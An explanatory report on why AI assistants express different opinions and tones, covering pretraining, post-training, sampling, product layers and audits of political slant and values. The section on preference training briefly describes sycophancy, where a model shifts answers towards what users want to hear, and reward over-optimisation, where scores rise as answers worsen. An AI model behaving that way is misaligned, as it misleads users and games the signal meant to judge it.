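# Why AI assistants differ in their stated opinions and tone

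## Models, assistants and stated opinions

An AI assistant is a software product that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are the best-known examples. Hundreds of millions of people use AI assistants, and some of their questions have no agreed answer, such as whether abortion should be legal, how heavily to tax the rich, or whether to forgive a friend. Assistants differ in the views they express on these questions and in how they express them.

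Suppose a person asks four assistants whether the law should allow assisted dying for the terminally ill. The first says yes, with safeguards, arguing that adults should control the end of their own lives. The second sets out the arguments from autonomy and from the protection of vulnerable patients without taking a side. The third declines to give a view. The fourth asks what the user thinks. These replies are hypothetical, but real products differ in similar ways. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems from six developers. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took positions with users of every political leaning, while Google's Gemma 4 refused everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 refused most users but answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time.

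### From text predictor to assistant

Every assistant contains a language model, the trained network that produces its text. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines how it works. The network consists of simple calculating units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. It takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Given "To be or not to", a model might put the highest probability on "be". Software adds a token to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats the step until the reply is complete.

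Developers build the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the network over text, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles, and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but is not much use for anything else. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares a base model's output with that of a model that has been through the second stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the second stage, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

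A base model has no settled way of answering a moral question. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict speeches, novels and forum threads well, a network has to model the people in them, including their goals and habits of speech. Such a network can continue a sermon against assisted dying or a pamphlet in favour of it, depending on how the text begins.

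Post-training, the second stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Timoneda gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with a similar question about Germany, as in a list of quiz questions. After training on pairs of questions and good answers, the model replies "Paris", a fact it had already learned in pretraining. Around 13,000 such pairs, and in one experiment only 1,000, were enough for models to follow instructions that were not in the examples. A small set of examples can therefore also shape how a model handles opinions. If the example answers always lay out both sides of a dispute, the model can learn to do the same for disputes the examples don't cover.

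The next stage is preference optimisation, in which the model learns to produce answers that human or AI judges rank higher. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method other developers followed, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts. The model wrote four to nine answers to each prompt, and human annotators ranked them. Developers use such rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much the judges would like the answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation, which needs less computation, omits the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the compared answers.

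According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model, token by token, towards imitating one particular text, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. A weakness of preference training is that the reward model only approximates what people want, and past a certain point a model can keep raising its score while its answers get worse. Judges also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, which is one cause of sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want to hear.

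For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that a computer has checked. They have no such check for answers about assisted dying, so someone has to decide what a good answer looks like. Developers write some of these decisions down in a model specification, which describes how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Annotators apply such rules along with their own judgement, and the reward model learns from both.

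### Sampling and temperature

The same system can answer the same question differently twice, partly by design. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then picks one partly by chance, which is called sampling. Suppose that, after the question about assisted dying, the model gives a 60 per cent probability to a reply that opens with "There are strong arguments on both sides" and 15 per cent to one that opens with "Yes". Most users will get the survey of arguments. Roughly one in seven will get the "Yes", and the rest of that reply will probably defend it, because the model generates each new token to follow the text so far.

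The temperature setting controls how randomly tokens are chosen. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen, and a high one spreads the choices more widely. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the reply repeatable.

In practice even that fails, for a reason the AI company Thinking Machines traced in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round their numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to a hundred billion billion and then subtracts a hundred billion billion, it returns zero, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the calculations behind a user's answer,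 which is enough to change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

Researchers call the resulting differences run-to-run variation, and its size depends on what the model is asked. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe and interesting, ten times each, and each model's scores hardly changed. A second survey used forced choice, which requires the model to pick one of the given options, and the models were less clearly distinguishable across repetitions. Both formats restrict how a model can answer, while a free reply of several paragraphs can vary by chance at many more points.

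### The layers around the model

An AI assistant is the whole product a person uses, which includes a good deal of software besides the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between a model and a system with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

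When a user asks the question about assisted dying, software might first pick which of the developer's models will handle it. A classifier, a program that sorts messages by type, may block the message before any model reads it. If the message gets through, the model receives it preceded by a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator that the user usually does not see and that may include directions for political topics. The product may also add notes from earlier conversations, if it has a memory, and passages from a web search. The model writes a reply, a filter may change it or hold it back, and the interface displays what remains. Any of these steps could turn a plain "yes" into a refusal. Developers disclose only part of this process, as Timoneda points out, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced the behaviour.

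Models and products also don't match one to one. Developers sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send text to the model and receive its reply without going through the consumer app. A shop's customer-service chatbot and a companion app can run on the same model under different names and with different system prompts, and one may discuss assisted dying at length while the other changes the subject. A product can also keep its name while the model behind it changes. Timoneda found that answers on abortion shifted between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, two releases of the model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

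The distinction also affects how to read research. Most studies use the API because it is the practical way to ask thousands of questions. Timoneda describes the six systems as deployed assistants, but reached three through APIs and ran the other three on local machines. The findings are therefore good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about what a subscriber sees in an app.

### Engagement, stance and tone

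Two answers can differ in several respects, and it helps to measure these separately. One is engagement, or whether the assistant takes a position at all. In the illustration, only the first assistant engages; the other three decline in different styles. What counts as a refusal is partly a convention. Many earlier audits recorded one only when the model said outright that it would not answer, which is rare. Timoneda also counts replies that discuss the question without taking a position, and under that definition refusals are common.

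Stance is the position expressed, such as support, neutral or oppose. A neutral stance is easy to confuse with a failure to engage, and this confusion has spoiled some measurements. Timoneda's scale for abortion runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Auditors typically place refusals at the midpoint, so a system that refuses every question will score 5. A system that always defends a compromise will also score 5, as will one that gives liberals a pro-choice answer and conservatives a pro-life one. Only the system that defends a compromise actually gave anyone the position that the average describes.

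Slant is the degree to which an answer favours one political side, as scored by people or AI judges. An answer can be slanted without taking a stance. For example, if a reply gives four vivid arguments for assisted dying and two weak ones against it, most readers would see that it favours assisted dying.

Tone covers an answer's warmth, directness, hedging, length, humour and formatting. Lambert compares two replies to a person panicking about a presentation. One tells the person to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests one practice run and says it is fine to rest. The advice is much the same, but the two would feel like different characters to talk to. On a contested question, tone can mislead people about an assistant's opinion. Two equally gentle assistants may hold opposite views, and an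 assistant that supports assisted dying in one curt sentence will seem more committed than one that supports it in six hedged paragraphs, even though their stance is identical.

### Stated opinions and held beliefs

A "stated opinion" is what an assistant says in answer to a question, whether or not the system believes it. Researchers read such statements in roughly three ways. On the first reading, the assistant is role-playing, and the opinion belongs to a character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a dialogue system to a performer in improvised theatre, who starts with no fixed part and settles into one as the scene goes on. Marks and colleagues think that post-training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, though they are unsure how much of the behaviour this explains. The second reading treats the opinion as a learned disposition, a stable tendency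 to answer in a certain way. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), some philosophical theories hold that a belief is nothing more than suitable dispositions of behaviour and thought, and on those theories systems built from language models can have beliefs. On the third, functional reading, a model believes something if treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict what it does. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether these are real beliefs. He attributes them to the individual conversation, so two chats with the same product may have different ones.

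In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a Llama model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to score whether the model represented the figure's outdated beliefs as true. On their scale, 0 marks the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Light fine-tuning made the model claim the figure's identity 98 per cent of the time, but it moved the score for the outdated beliefs by only 0.05, and the model stood by them under challenge in 14 per cent of cases. More thorough character training moved the score by 0.12, and the model then stood by the beliefs 62 per cent of the time. Evidently, what a model says can change a great deal while its internal representation of the facts barely changes. The probes are open to doubt, however.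 Millière and Buckner cite work in which similar probes did worse than chance on negated versions of their training statements.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Models trained towards a belief in their own worthlessness were up to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained towards the opposite belief. The training seems to have produced a disposition that extends beyond the stated belief, but the effect was inconsistent. Conformity did not change, and one measure moved in the opposite direction to the prediction.

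The best support for the functional reading comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder studied three fields, including decisions about whether to test a patient for kidney disease. In each field, they gave every model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time; weaker models were much less predictable. But each case concerned a matter of fact, so these results don't show whether one number would also predict a model's answers about assisted dying. Answers that change with the wording of the question are a standard reason to doubt that language models have beliefs at all.

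Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives a further reason for care with the word "belief". A simple chat system cannot check whether a pot is full of water, and much of what people mean by belief involves creatures that can check such things and change their minds. Shanahan thinks the need for caution lessens as developers add vision and other capabilities. But an assistant cannot check an opinion about assisted dying by looking, and an observer can record only what the assistant said, how it said it, and whether it says the same thing again.

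## How far today's assistants differ and where they agree

On political questions, current assistants differ widely in how often they argue only one side, but much less in which side they argue. The best-known figures come from a test that The Washington Post published in June 2026. The newspaper put 30 researcher-designed questions on American politics to the models behind six assistants, with personalisation off, and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The full split below comes from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

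| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Each answer counts for about three percentage points, so Claude and Grok differ by only one answer in the first column. The larger gaps are harder to dismiss: GPT-5.5 gave only one side on 25 of the 30 questions, Grok on 22 and Gemini on two. But more than nine in ten one-sided answers leaned left for every model except Grok, whose 22 split 12 to 10. This was true even of Arya, which its maker, the right-wing social network Gab, describes as "built with Christian values and conservative principles".

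GPT-5.5 backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades. Grok gave only the right-leaning position on trans rights, which Elon Musk shares. When the models were asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favor, that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Post's scoring counted this argument towards Gemini's balance, which is a reason to examine that scoring more closely.

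### What the word limit and the scoring did

The Post's thirty-word limit allows about two sentences, so an assistant that would normally give each side a paragraph has to compress both into a line or drop one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that measured the effect by removing the Post's constraints one after another. With the original instructions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers about as often as the Post had found. The share fell to 62 per cent without the word limit and to 34 per cent without any of the Post's instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the three figures were 38, 17 and 9 per cent.

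The other instructions, which look harmless, told the model to write at a ninth-grade level, avoid the first person, not mention the prompt and not give "the essay" a title. The instruction about the title seemed to matter more than the one about reading level, possibly because "essay" suggests writing that defends a thesis. The differences between individual instructions were within the margin of error, so that explanation is a guess, but their combined effect is too large to be chance.

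The replication also excluded questions on which one position is fringe, keeping only those where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Most Republicans would not favour conquering territory for its resources, for example, so an assistant that argues only against it is hardly siding with Democrats. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave left-only answers 16 per cent of the time and Claude never did.

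Relying on one reporter to score the answers was a smaller problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored the Post's answers independently, it matched the reporter's labels on 178 of 180. The main problem is that the labels show whether an argument appears but not how much weight it gets. As a commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out, a model could mention both sides every time, choose the left-wing policy whenever asked to choose, and still be labelled balanced. The replication therefore had AI judges score preference as well. Even without the constraints and the fringe questions, 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers showed some preference for the left, against 30 per cent of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's leanings were mild, and the judges placed only about one in ten of its answers solidly on the left.

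These finer scores depend more on the grader. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Claude and GPT-5 graded answers using the same definition of even-handedness and sometimes disagreed, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the two sides got answers of comparable substance and quality.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That share includes responses to requests for things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so it reveals little about how ChatGPT answers questions about the death penalty. In its own tests, OpenAI found moderate bias when the prompt was challenging and emotionally charged.

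The Post's percentages therefore overstate how one-sided an ordinary conversation would be. Its ranking of the two models in the replication is more reliable, because GPT-5.5 was more one-sided than Claude at every step. Other methods show similar differences in willingness to take sides. Researchers at the think tank Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, and *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. GPT-5.5 was also more one-sided than Claude in Timoneda's abortion conversations.

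### The Economist's map of values

American party politics is a narrow test for products that people use worldwide. In June 2026 The Economist gave 25 models the questionnaire of the World Values Survey, which maps cultural differences across more than a hundred countries. In a typical item, respondents say how far they agree that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The Italian news site Il Post describes the results in *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* ("Chatbots are moderately progressive").

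The answers place each country on a map with two axes. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of minorities, trust in other people and concern for the environment. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion and family, up to secular ones, which include acceptance of abortion and euthanasia. Protestant European countries lie to the right, Catholic ones such as Italy near the middle, and Muslim countries mostly at the lower left. A model's answers to the same questions place it on the same map, showing which countries it falls near.

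All but one of the models fell in the right-hand half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further than Sweden, the most extreme country on the map. The exception was Talkie, whose developers trained it on texts published before 1931. No model came close to the countries of Latin America and Africa, and even Talkie was less traditional than they were. Compared with the range of human societies, the models form a group, which includes products from San Francisco, Paris and Hangzhou.

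Assistants within the group can differ widely, and the developer's name does not predict their positions well. In *Godless Hippies*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz noted that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are nearly identical on the map, though different companies made them on different continents. He also noted that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lie at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis, though they come from the same company. A third DeepSeek model, V3.2, was unusually conservative on issues such as abortion, same-sex marriage and American gun control, on which Chinese models otherwise tended to be progressive. Questions about DeepSeek's views on abortion should therefore specify the release.

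A map with two axes also loses information, so models that are close together on it can still give a user noticeably different answers to a particular question. Two models can share the same point even if, for instance, one model's answers show more tolerance of minorities and the other's show more concern about the environment. *AI Bias*, which compares GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models on items from the same survey, reports meaningful differences in their average answers and in how their answers spread across the options.

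### Eight models and 119 positions

Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a worldview survey that covers politics, human nature, knowledge, morality and the cosmos. It has 42 questions with a total of 119 possible positions. The models came from six developers and included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model took the survey ten times, one question at a time, with the options in a new order each time.

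All eight models gave the same verdict in all ten rounds on 53 of the 119 positions. They endorsed the views that people are equal and interdependent, that human nature is a product of both biology and environment, that the social and political order is unjust, and that life is worth living. They also favoured cooperation and harmony with nature. The widest splits were over whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge, whether mechanical causes explain the world, and whether magic or ritual can bring things about. Another of the widest splits was over collectivism, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese, endorsed.

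The figure of 53 can make the models seem to agree more than they do, because it counts positions that every model rejected as well as those that every model endorsed. If a question has three options and all eight models pick the first, that one shared answer counts as three unanimous positions. But unanimity is a strict standard, since a single stray reply among 80 breaks it. Nobody has established human norms for this survey, so we can't tell whether eight people would have agreed more or less.

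A second calculation avoids some of these problems. Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared completed surveys two at a time and calculated how often the answers to the same question differed. For surveys from two different models the average was 22 per cent, or about nine of the 42 questions. For two surveys from the same model it was 13 per cent, or between five and six questions. Every model's surveys differed less from each other than from other models' surveys, so the differences between models are real. But giving the survey twice to one model would produce, on average, more than half as much disagreement as giving it once to each of two models. Claude Opus 5's answers differed between its own surveys only 5 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's differed 21 per cent of the time, almost as often as the answers of two different models.

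The study's other questionnaire, on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, does have human norms, from 5,171 adults. As a group, the models differed from one another less than people do, and they rated the world below the human average on all four qualities. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception, scoring close to the human average on three. The adults were volunteers and mostly American, so the norms describe a fairly specific group.

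Lopez-Sola and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training to find out why assistants describe the world more negatively than people do. The base model scored within the human range on good, safe and alive, and just below it on enticing. The post-trained version scored significantly lower on good, safe and alive, close to the other assistants, and about the same as the base model on enticing. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate harm in many kinds of requests may describe the world as less safe, but they have not tested this. The comparison covers one pair of models from one developer, and the base model had to answer in a slightly different format because it has no chat mode. Still, the result suggests how separate companies could produce assistants with a similar outlook without copying one another, since all of them train their models to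 avoid harm.

The results are missing one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined to complete either questionnaire. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 answered both.

### The same phrases from different companies

Assistants also write similar things when they aren't asked for an opinion. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used software to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

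Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which hardly resemble each other. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They found that pairs of answers with different ideas in response to the same request typically scored about 0.7, and that between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that the original study had treated as convergence.

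Part of the effect held up, as the original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 in similarity two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected their own time metaphors from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Neither team had people answer the same requests, and people may also favor the river metaphor. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with people in 13 languages, and in every language the models' answers clustered more tightly than the people's. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for answers from different models, so switching assistants gives more variety than asking the same one again.

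All this is good evidence that assistants share writing habits, but weaker evidence that they share opinions. For example, essays for and against the death penalty would share most of their vocabulary, and an embedding could well place them close together.

### Asking, answering and declining

The differences are easier to see when a request leaves the model some choice about how to respond. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, August 2026) compared six models on 100 ordinary requests, each paired with a second version that added a mild conflict of values. One request was to comfort a friend whose father had just died, and its second version added an instruction to be excessively cheerful and playful. All six models labeled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and each answer got the label that most of the other five models chose.

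Even before the conflict was added, the models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question on 60 of the 100 requests and Llama 3.3 70B on 42. No other model asked more than five times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro just wrote the message without ever asking. These questions were not about opinions, and some of the requests were vague enough to justify asking for details, so the result reflects manner more than values. The judges also agreed only moderately on how to label the plain versions, but a user would quickly notice the difference between 60 and zero.

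Jalal-Kamali could look inside Llama's network because Meta publishes the model's weights. He found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished requests Llama would answer from those where it would ask a question. Strengthening the pattern raised the share of requests where Llama asked a question from 40 to 86 per cent on a set of 50 test requests, and removing it cut the number of questions from 21 to 9. Removing a random pattern of the same size made almost no difference. Llama therefore learned its tendency to ask in training, and no system prompt or filter is needed to explain it. Claude may be similar, but its weights are not public.

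With the awkward instruction in place, the models had to weigh obedience against kindness or good sense. Claude Opus declined the framing and offered something more suitable on 91 of the 100 requests, GPT-5 on 89, Qwen3.7-Max on 61, DeepSeek-R1 on 41, Gemini on 23 and Llama on 12. An assistant's manner in one situation is not a reliable guide to its manner in another. GPT-5 came close to Opus here, although it had almost never asked a clarifying question, and Llama, which had asked so often, mostly complied.

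### Shared values, different readiness to take sides

These results would be consistent with each other if assistants shared a broad ranking of values and differed mainly in whether they take a side, how they resolve particular trade-offs, and what they say about a few issues. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The Post's one-sided answers mostly pointed the same way, though their number varied more than tenfold. The Economist's models fell into one half of the map. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that American values persist in Chinese models, and it cites earlier research in which models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic were confident that drivers should avoid pedestrians and uncertain about assisted suicide.

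Another set of Jalal-Kamali's requests asked for practical help in situations with a moral side, such as having missed a deadline and let down a team at work. Depending on the model, 86 to 99 of the 100 answers raised moral considerations in some form, but the models presented them differently. Llama put the ethics first on 77 requests and withheld the tactical advice. Qwen did that on only 25, and on 68 it presented the same considerations as good strategy, recommending honesty, for example, because it protects a reputation. The judges often disagreed about which form an answer took, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But a reader who saw only the style might conclude that Llama favors honesty and Qwen favors getting ahead, even though both recommended much the same thing.

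Il Post's journalists asked five assistants how worrying the links are between Giorgia Meloni's party and Italian post-fascism, and all five summarised the debate without taking a position. The journalists then asked whether Meloni should definitively renounce that past. Only Mistral's assistant answered outright, and it said yes. This was a single exchange with each assistant, so chance may have played a part. Still, it illustrates how assistants can respond alike to one question and differently to the next, even when their first answers show no sign of differing values.

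Some of the evidence fits poorly with the theory that assistants share the same values except on a few issues. Grok differs from the others in more than how often it takes a side, since ten of its 22 one-sided answers leaned right. In The Economist's test, Grok 4.2 was also the only model to deny that tighter control of gun purchases could make the United States safer. The theory explains less with each exception, and besides guns and trans rights it would need exceptions for collectivism in two Chinese models and for much of the traditional–secular axis in DeepSeek.

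The largest study of the question supports both sides. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries and scored the answers on ten basic values, including security, achievement, universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and stimulation (novelty and excitement). They then mapped the models in the same space as about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries were from each other, and the leading commercial models mostly clustered near the same rare human type. Zhang and colleagues call this a "value core".

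Their detailed results are less consistent. Stimulation came first for all six GPT models in their main table, for DeepSeek and for Kimi K2. Universalism came first for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for Doubao, the assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. Of Anthropic's two models, achievement came first for Claude Opus 4.6 and stimulation for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini was nearly three times as far from the human average as Doubao. These models therefore do not have a "shared ranking" in the sense of the same values in the same order. Stimulation, which means novelty and excitement, is also a strange leading value for products known for their caution, which raises some doubt about whether survey items reflect values in a model as they do in a person.

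Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of the 21 models they describe in detail varied less in their answers than the population of any country. This compares one model answering many times with many people answering once, so it isn't clear evidence of uniformity. One person who took the survey repeatedly would presumably also vary less than a country's population.

An assistant that declines to take sides gives no evidence about which side it would take, and this is the hardest problem for the shared-values reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the Post only two one-sided answers. Both leaned left, but two answers are weak evidence. In forced-choice surveys, which require an answer, a smaller model from the same family, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored higher than Sweden on self-expression values. Gemini 3.1 Pro might score similarly and simply keep its preferences out of its political answers. But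 the two are different models, and DeepSeek's releases show that models from the same family can differ.

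## How training data and post-training shape stated views

A model could first acquire an opinion in pretraining, because the text includes people arguing about politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled about a million documents from the public pretraining data of three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. It left out collections of code and mathematics and used two language models to sort the rest into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5 per cent of the documents leaned either way. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a check on news articles the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones.

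The researchers also measured positions on eight policy issues, including migration, the welfare state, environmental protection, and law and order. For each issue, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it, then divided by the sum of the two. If 300 documents supported a larger welfare state and 100 opposed it, the score would be 0.5. They scored the models on the same scale, from −1 to 1, using 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, including one calling for free childcare for all parents at least three days a week. Each model responded to 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each.

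The two sets of scores are strongly correlated, with an average correlation coefficient of 0.88 across seven pairings of a model with a dataset. A coefficient of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.

That figure is less conclusive than it sounds. Each coefficient comes from eight points, one per issue, so a single unusual issue can change it a good deal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Falcon runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it runs from just below zero to 0.93. The issues also aren't independent, since people who want a larger welfare state often want more environmental protection. Five of the seven pairings involve versions of one model, OLMo 3.

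More issues would narrow the intervals but would not establish cause. The pretraining datasets are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's data about as well as Falcon's own. The match therefore can't show that a model got its positions from the particular documents its developer used. A third factor could also explain the match. For example, if developers chose post-training answers that happened to share the documents' slant, a finished model's answers would match the documents even if the documents had no effect. Testing for cause would require training the same model on different text and comparing the answers. Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim and leave experiments that modify the data to future work.

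### A model without the modern web

Talkie comes fairly close to such an experiment. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes training this model, which has 13 billion weights, on English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings from before 1931. Talkie was the only model outside the "self-expression" half of The Economist's map of values, as one would expect if models absorb the values of their text. Its answers are dated in other ways too. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it says that a second world war is unlikely and describes 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

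But Talkie's post-training was also unusual. Levine and colleagues took the first example answers they trained it on from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) quotes Talkie's advice that a gentleman should call on a lady between two and six in the afternoon, and no more than once a fortnight in winter. That answer could come from the books in its pretraining data or from the etiquette manuals in its fine-tuning.

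In the later stages of Talkie's training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers during preference optimisation, and a last round of fine-tuning used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller, earlier version wrote in listicles after this kind of training. Some later text also got past the date filter, and Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Any effect of these modern influences on Talkie's values should have made it more like the other models, so the remaining distance is reasonable evidence that old text matters. This result doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the etiquette manuals.

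A cleaner comparison is possible because the team also trained a second model on modern web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The project's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers this model for controlled comparisons. Levine and colleagues compared the two models on knowledge, language and arithmetic, but not on opinions. If someone gave both models identical post-training and then the same values survey, any large difference in their answers would have to come from the pretraining text.

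### One base model, two sets of examples

Post-training is much cheaper than pretraining, so a university laboratory can train one base model several times and change only the examples. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They saved copies of each model during training to find out when its answers changed.

The researchers took their questions from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people from 75 countries wrote about values and controversial subjects. They reworded the prompts as questions, removed the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, or 550 in total. One question was whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration. Each saved model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or did neither.

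Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the average of these probabilities over all the questions and answers on that topic:

value on topic T = average of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

If the averages for immigration were 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10, those three numbers would be the model's value on immigration. GPT-4o's labels seem dependable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 92 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's labels matched GPT-4o's on 93 per cent of a much larger sample. But "neutral" covers both refusals and balanced discussions, which matters for interpreting the results.

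The study tracks change with two measures. Drift magnitude is the difference in one of the three probabilities between the start and end of a training stage. If support rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.09 means the change was nearly complete after 9 per cent of training.

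Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on one of two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. After the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, the probability that it took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When the same base model was trained on Alpaca instead, that probability rose by only 0.01, and the probability that it supported immigration rose by 0.15.

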